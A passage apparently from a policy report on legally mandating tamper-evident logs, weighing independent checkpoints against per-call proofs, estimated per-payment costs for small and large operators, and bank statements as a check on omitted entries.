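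A law can avoid most of this by requiring a property instead of a format. For example, it could require someone independent of the operator to hold regular checkpoints of the log, and leave the choice of technology open. Ansari thinks other vendors could adopt the existing provider signatures within 6 to 12 months of a mandate, but that proof for third parties would first need further specification. This difference in maturity is a good reason to require checkpoints before per-call proofs.

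The burden on small operators is harder to avoid, because most of the cost is staff time that doesn't shrink with the number of payments. Timestamps and witnesses would cost the purchasing firm about $1.66 for each of its 400 large payments. On the same assumptions, a firm with ten such payments a month would pay about $62 for each, or about $290 with an attested gateway. Ready-made services might reduce these figures considerably, but hardly any exist yet. A rule could exempt small firms, but their customers would have to trust the firm's own account.

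A mandate for tamper evidence alone would also fail to address omissions, the most common reason a log is misleading. For payments, the law could let the auditor get the statement directly from the bank, which would cost little and require no new format.
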